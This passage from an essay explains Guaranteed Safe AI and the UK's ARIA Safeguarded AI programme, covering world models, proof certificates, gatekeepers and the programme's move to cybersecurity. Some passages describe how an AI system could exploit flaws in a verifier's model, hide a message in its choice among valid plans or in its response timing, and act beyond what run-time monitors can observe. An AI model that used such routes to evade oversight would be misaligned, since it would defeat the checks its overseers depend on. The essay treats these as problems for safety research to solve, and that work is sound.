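Suppose that the true value of p is 0.25, which makes the true risk about 0.8%, and that the specification tolerates 5%. The machine is safe enough, but the engineers can prove it only if they can rule out every value of p above about 0.366. If their measurements can't rule out 0.4, the verifier rejects a good controller. To narrow the interval, they have to watch the machine run. They then rely again on the statistical testing that GS AI tries to go beyond, which assumes that conditions will stay the same.

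An early commenter on davidad's OAA post thought much of the difficulty lay here. The plan relies on a credal set wide enough that, for any harmful scheme, at least one model in the set shows the harm. The set must also keep enough ordinary probability for reasonable policies to pass. The commenter thought that if this could work, there should be a tiny example in which only policies of some new, milder kind satisfy the theorem. The commenter reported that davidad agreed and planned to demonstrate one.

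davidad has been frank about the risk. In the comments collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, he calls paralysis, where the AI system does nothing, the most likely failure. He also grants that sound bounds might not be tight enough, and gives OAA only about a 30% chance of working in time. He expects some valuable tasks to escape paralysis, such as robots that install solar panels without harming animals and talk to people only from a highly structured script. Joe Collman, in a reply to davidad, doubted that a system could be free to help in ways nobody had considered and yet be unable to do harm.

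In a comment under Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains more sharply that advocates talk about well-understood, closed domains when discussing feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI when discussing importance. Hatfield-Dodds finds this just as frustrating when the two arguments come from different advocates, as they often do. Hatfield-Dodds also calls it "risible" to claim that sound models can be tight enough to establish anything useful.

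Ammann's post offers a partial answer. Each application may be narrow, but the same workflow could produce many of them, and secure software and infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI system could do. This position is coherent and more modest than the 2024 paper's. Ammann favours domains that chaotic dynamics do not dominate, whereas the paper's examples include an AI agent that stabilises the climate.

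Hatfield-Dodds also asked for a demonstration. Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024) included among its projects a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, and Hatfield-Dodds bet $10,000 against $1,000 that this project would fail. Hatfield-Dodds wins if no such design, with at least three physical copies, exists by the end of 2026. If one does exist, lock-pickers have until the end of 2027 to defeat it.

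### How errors accumulate

Even a good model will sometimes be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε, whatever has happened before. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model then satisfies it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 leaves a bound of about 37%, and an ε of 0.000001 leaves one of about 99.9%. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. In a year it takes about 31.5 million, and even the smaller ε then leaves a bound close to zero. Keeping the bound at 99.9% for a year would require an ε of about 3 in 100 billion. The true probability may be far higher than the bound, because many model errors do no harm, but only the bound is guaranteed.

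The formula also needs a value for ε, and it is hard to see how anyone would know it. Suppose the model is wrong in one state out of a million. A policy that moved among the states at random would meet the error about once in a million steps. But if the model wrongly predicts a high reward in that state, a policy chosen by an optimiser may go there every time, and ε is then close to 1. Measurements made under one policy are therefore a poor guide to ε under the next. The commenter on the OAA post also noticed that whatever searches for the policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

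One way to restrain the search is to limit how many solutions are acceptable. If 1,024 plans all satisfy the specification, an AI system can hide a ten-bit message in its choice, or pick a plan that exploits a flaw in the model. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit, although a commenter pointed out that the time it takes to answer can also carry information. A designer might achieve uniqueness by asking for the plan that uses the fewest resources, but if the model is flawed, the plan it ranks best may be one that relies on the flaw.

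The main replies concern what happens after deployment. One is to use run-time monitors and backup controllers, as in the plan for self-driving cars. In the black-box simplex architecture, the version Ammann describes, the verifier checks only that the backup could still recover the situation over the next couple of steps, so nobody has to prove that the advanced controller is safe.

The water tank overflows at 100 cm, and its level changes by at most 5 cm a minute. If the backup controller takes three minutes to close the inlet, the level may rise another 15 cm after it takes over, so it can recover from any level up to 84 cm. The advanced controller may therefore run for another minute whenever the level is at most 79 cm, and the backup takes over at 80 cm or above. The proof is short and covers any advanced controller, but it depends on the 5 cm limit and the three-minute closing time.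 The guarantee would no longer hold if a burst pipe raised the level by 30 cm in a minute.

The other common suggestion is to deploy a policy for short periods. Operators would run it for a fixed time, then shut it down or move it to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. At an ε of one in a million, each period of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% guarantee. Over a thousand periods, or a million steps, the formula again gives 37%. So short periods help only if people learn something between periods and correct the model.

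Hatfield-Dodds likes run-time monitoring but remarks that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee!" That is a little unfair, since the guarantee was always conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But the remark does show how much of the safety would come from observation. A monitor can also check only what the sensors measure, and it may detect an error only after the harm has happened.

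In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange proposes measuring the model's reliability continuously. Researchers can already bound how far a simplified model's transition probabilities and rewards differ from those of the environment, but these bounds tend to be conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Delgrange wants the agent to update them locally as it works. In one example, a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but it has never seen the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracked where the data came from would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would avoid it or plan less far ahead.

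This replaces the single ε with one for each part of the world, which is an improvement because it shows where an optimiser has gone beyond the evidence. A related method, safe policy improvement, considers every model that is consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it outperforms the existing one under all of them. It needs a lot of data and so far works mainly in small settings. Delgrange's paper is a research agenda without experiments, and no amount of local data would reveal a forklift that comes once a year.

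### What AI theorem proving has changed

The difficulty of finding proofs was a serious objection in its own right when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024, but that objection has since become much weaker. In May 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Archive for May, 2026* that an internal OpenAI model had refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson considers this one of the central problems in discrete geometry.

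The techniques behind the most impressive mathematical proofs do not carry over directly to software verification, according to the announcement of a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg in Lummis's *GSAI Seminar March 2026*. Even so, Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and in 27% in Lean. ARIA has since shifted its own programme towards tools that AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts.

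Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. AI's success in mathematics is no evidence for or against this, because a theorem about points in a plane is true of the points as defined, and nobody has to check the definition against the real world. Ammann expected AI to help with modelling too, much as davidad had in OAA. Coding agents now write working models of small games, which gives that expectation some support.

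Proofs that are quick to produce make one part of the modelling problem easier. Engineers could ask for a certificate at p ≤ 0.3, then at 0.35 and 0.4, and learn within minutes which assumptions the guarantee depends on most. They would then know what to measure, but would still have to measure it. The policies they were checking would come from AI systems that had also become better at finding errors in the model.

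## What the UK's Safeguarded AI programme planned and what it now funds

Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59m, began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. ARIA originally wanted a working demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where an AI system would outperform existing methods and come with a proof of safety. It has since cancelled the two competitions that were meant to lead to this demonstration, and its newest projects are about software and hardware security.

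### The gatekeeper plan

In Dalrymple's founding thesis, a gatekeeper decides whether an AI system may act. The work starts with several copies of an existing frontier model, each trained further for a different job:

1. Some copies help scientists and affected groups propose changes to a world model and a safety specification. People review every change in a version-control system, as in OAA.
2. Another copy becomes a controller, for example for a power grid, through training that rewards it for being easy to verify.
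3. A proof-search system looks for a proof certificate showing that the controller keeps the probability of harm below an agreed limit, under every starting condition the world model allows.
4. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate. Operators deploy the controller only if the certificate passes.

Dalrymple would limit the copies in step 1 to roughly human ability, while the controller and the proof search could be strongly superhuman. The limit makes sense because human reviewers have to catch any false assumption in the world model, so they need to keep up with whatever proposes the assumptions.

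Under a sample specification in the thesis, the probability that the controller harms at least one person who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000. To evaluate this, the verifier compares two versions of each possible future, one with the controller and one without, in which the weather, equipment failures and other unknowns are the same. Suppose a grid controller blacks out one district to save three others. If anyone in the first district comes to harm and would otherwise have kept their power, that future counts towards the probability of harm, no matter how many people the controller saved.

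ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, and Dalrymple matched each to an objection that its results should answer.

| Original technical area | What it would produce | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | A language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software for editing and checking them | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world |
| TA2 Machine learning | AI that helps write world models, finds proofs and trains verifiable controllers | Provably safe systems would not be competitive |
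| TA3 Applications | A controller in everyday use by a real organisation | Nobody would adopt such systems |

ARIA planned to make TA1 public so that rival developers could check each other's certificates, and to keep TA2 secret because a method for making AI reliably satisfy any specification would also work for a malicious one. According to its archived funding calls, ARIA set aside £18m for a single non-profit to do the TA2 research and first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing proposals.

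### The hope for international agreement

A gatekeeper protects the world only if the developers of the most powerful AI use one. Dalrymple hoped that a successful programme would produce a global scientific consensus that gatekeepers were feasible, which would make it rational for rival powers to agree to use them. An appendix to the thesis models this as a game between two players. Each player either restricts its superhuman AI to systems with quantitative guarantees ("safe") or develops AI in the usual way ("mainstream"). A score of 0 means an AI catastrophe, and 1 means winning the race with a mainstream system that turns out to be aligned. The table gives one player's expected score.

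| This player's choice | Other player chooses safe | Other player chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is safe or mainstream, so both matching outcomes are stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each player needs good reason to expect the other to cooperate, and the consensus was supposed to provide it.

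The result depends on the inputs, including a 50% chance of catastrophe from mainstream development and 0.6% from safe development. Dalrymple chose 50% to represent minimal confidence either way. With a 10% chance and the other inputs unchanged, choosing mainstream development against a safe player would score about 0.89. Each side would then do better by defecting, even though both would prefer mutual safety to mutual defection. So the plan needed both a working gatekeeper and governments that accepted a high estimate of the danger.

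### One language for many kinds of model

A power grid mixes several kinds of behaviour. A circuit breaker is open or closed, voltage varies continuously, wind is random, and nobody can assign a probability to what a saboteur will do. Scientists usually describe these with different tools, such as differential equations for continuous change and Markov processes for random steps. Dalrymple wanted a common foundation in which people could define modelling languages for all of these and connect models written in them. A lockdown in an epidemic model could then change the demand for electricity in a grid model.

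ARIA's researchers are building this foundation on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine. Circuits, programs and chains of chemical reactions can all be drawn as diagrams of connected parts, and category theory provides general rules for joining these diagrams. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the goal to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases.

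One difficulty is combining randomness with Knightian uncertainty. Suppose one person tosses a fair coin and another calls heads or tails. A call made before the toss is right half the time, but a caller who sees the coin first could be right always, never or anything in between. The order matters here, unlike with two independent coin tosses. A world model that gets the order wrong could treat a saboteur who waits for a storm as one who picks a day in advance, and the resulting proof would understate the risk. Participants in the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether giving each unknown its own name could remove the dependence on order.

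ARIA funded 22 theory projects under TA1. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, they should jointly produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. One project, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, extends supermartingale certificates to temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. The certificate for the danger-level machine bounded the chance of one bad event. With temporal logic, engineers can also state requirements such as "a shutdown follows every alarm".

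Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers each lead a theory project. Their paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (April 2026) addresses how to combine proofs. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs, which shows that disturbances die out. In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers prove something about each part of a system under an assumption about its neighbours, then show that the parts satisfy one another's assumptions.

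A small example shows why this is useful. Two regions of a grid have frequency errors of size x and y. Alone, each region halves its error every minute, but once they are connected, each also picks up part of the other's:

next x ≤ 0.5x + 0.3y

next y ≤ 0.5y + 0.4x

Suppose both errors are at most d. The first region's engineers can prove that their error will be at most 0.8d a minute later, assuming only that their neighbour's error is at most d now. The second region's engineers can prove a bound of 0.9d in the same way. The larger of the two errors therefore shrinks by at least 10% a minute, so it is a Lyapunov function for the whole grid, and neither team needed the other's detailed model. Proving that each region is stable alone would not have been enough. If each region picked up 0.7 of its neighbour's error, two errors of 1 could both grow to 1.2, although each region would still be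 stable alone.

Combining proofs like this could make large world models much more practical, because engineers could replace one component without redoing every proof.

### The first application projects

Dalrymple's criteria for applications favoured domains that scientists already understand, that can be measured in detail and that stay predictable after small disturbances. World models are easiest to build in such domains, so success there would only partly answer the critics who say that GS AI works in closed domains. Nine teams took part in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They were to find out what users needed and draft models and specifications by hand, with controllers to come later.

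The team that ARIA describes in most detail worked on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its leaders, Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, run the start-up HASH. According to ARIA's programme page, they interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. They are now working with companies to build and test products.

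HASH also makes Petrinaut, a browser-based Petri net editor and simulator that contributes to the programme's toolkit. A Petri net represents a process as tokens moving between places. In a model of vaccine deliveries, for instance, a shipment might use up one "approved batch" token and one "free lorry" token. A verifier could check whether any sequence of events would allow an unapproved batch to be shipped.

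### Why ARIA changed course

In November 2025 ARIA stopped the TA2 competition shortly before applications for the £18m award closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills the TA2 team was meant to develop, and that ARIA would more likely than not have chosen no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop at once, and Dalrymple agreed that they should.

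ARIA moved the £18m to TA1 and widened its scope from controllers for physical systems to software, hardware and teams of AI agents. Dalrymple hoped that AI companies would train their models on the open-source tools. An incorrect program is less likely to pass a proof checker than a set of test cases, because the proof checker requires it to be correct on every input.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of TA3, which would have funded applications in physical systems, but let the first-phase projects finish. It had wanted to show that deploying certified AI systems for particular tasks was much safer than giving people general chat access. That would reduce the overall risk only if the most dangerous models were not openly available, because anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without someone else controlling their access. ARIA concluded that AI progress had falsified the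 hypothesis that such models would not be openly available.

By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had stepped down after almost three years as programme director, handed over to Nora Ammann and become a technical adviser (ARIA, 2026). Ammann's thesis in May renumbered the areas as TA1 (tooling) and TA2 (applications), with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and turned the programme towards making society more resilient to AI-enabled attacks.

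ARIA's programme page listed Ammann as programme director in mid-October 2026. By 2 December, the page's team list no longer included Ammann or anyone else with that title, although the page still carried the announcement of Ammann's appointment. It is unclear who directs the programme now.

These decisions provide little evidence for or against rich world models. ARIA's reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. An agency might give such reasons to avoid admitting a technical failure, but ARIA cancelled both competitions before any winner could start work on the large models the competitions were meant to produce.

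Dalrymple did give one reason related to difficulty, which was that he expected AI to change society sooner than he had thought, and information technology gives much faster feedback than physical systems do. This suggests he doubted that certified controllers for power grids would arrive in time to matter, though it doesn't show that he thought them impossible. The first cancellation rested on the expectation that general-purpose models will learn to write good world models without a dedicated effort. That expectation has not yet been tested on anything as complicated as a grid.

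### A much smaller world model

By December 2026, eight cybersecurity projects shared £22m, averaging £2.75m each. Their aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's call for proposals describes such projects in more detail through illustrative examples.

One is a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to remote machines. The attacker can send it any bytes and tries to crash it, confuse it or get in without permission. The world model needs only the possible inputs, the attacker's powers and some assumptions about the underlying hardware and software, much as in code translation. The model can also allow every possible input and still give a useful guarantee, because a program can safely reject any bytes it doesn't recognise, whereas a self-driving car cannot be safe against every conceivable movement of a pedestrian.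 Software therefore largely avoids the trade-off between making a model broad enough to be true and making it specific enough to be useful.

Another example is a control program for a private network built on WireGuard, a widely used system for encrypted connections. The program decides which devices may join and what each can reach. The proof would show that only authorised devices can discover or reach a resource, including after somebody changes a key or revokes a device's access. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues the identities does so correctly.

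ARIA expects AI to make this kind of proof affordable. The verification of seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified software withstood attacks by professionals on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

ARIA excludes attacks from the small model if they work by deceiving people, exploiting badly configured systems, tampering with suppliers or measuring physical signals from a chip. It estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Even within that share, an attacker can exploit flaws below the verified layer, because a compiler may introduce a bug into correct source code and a processor may not behave as its manual describes. Extending the proof to these lower layers raises the modelling problem again, though on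 a smaller scale and for objects that people designed. It requires a better model of the hardware, but manufacturers often describe a processor's behaviour only in prose, with ambiguities that surface when two implementations disagree.

### What people still have to check

Ammann argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these carefully. Suppose a specification requires that a revoked laptop receive no new keys but does not mention connections that are already open. An AI system could produce a valid proof for a network that leaves a stolen laptop connected. Part of TA1 therefore funds tools that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions and present them to reviewers. ARIA offered £14.2m for the tools' interfaces and the software behind them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's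 *ARIA* (2025).

An outsider also needs evidence that the proof is about the system actually in use, not some other version, and the proof checker must be sound. ARIA expects AI proof search to find any flaws in the checker, because a system that searches hard for anything the checker will accept may find a bug before it finds a proof. ARIA therefore included verifying the checkers among the targets it suggested to applicants.

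The cybersecurity projects also use red teaming, which Dalrymple's first thesis considered inadequate on its own. Under the plan in the call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, then an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the final week is for reviewing the results. But here a proof covers the behaviour inside the model, so the red team can concentrate on whether the specification, the threat model and the hardware assumptions are right.

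Richer world models remain a stated aim. Ammann's thesis lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications, some of them with run-time monitors and backup controllers. It also includes climate, epidemics and the economy, where Ammann suggests that verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an epidemic would have no internal contradictions, which would help scientists who combine work from many sources, but it could still be wrong about how the disease spreads. Ammann left open whether progress would justify another call for applications in 2027, the programme's final year.
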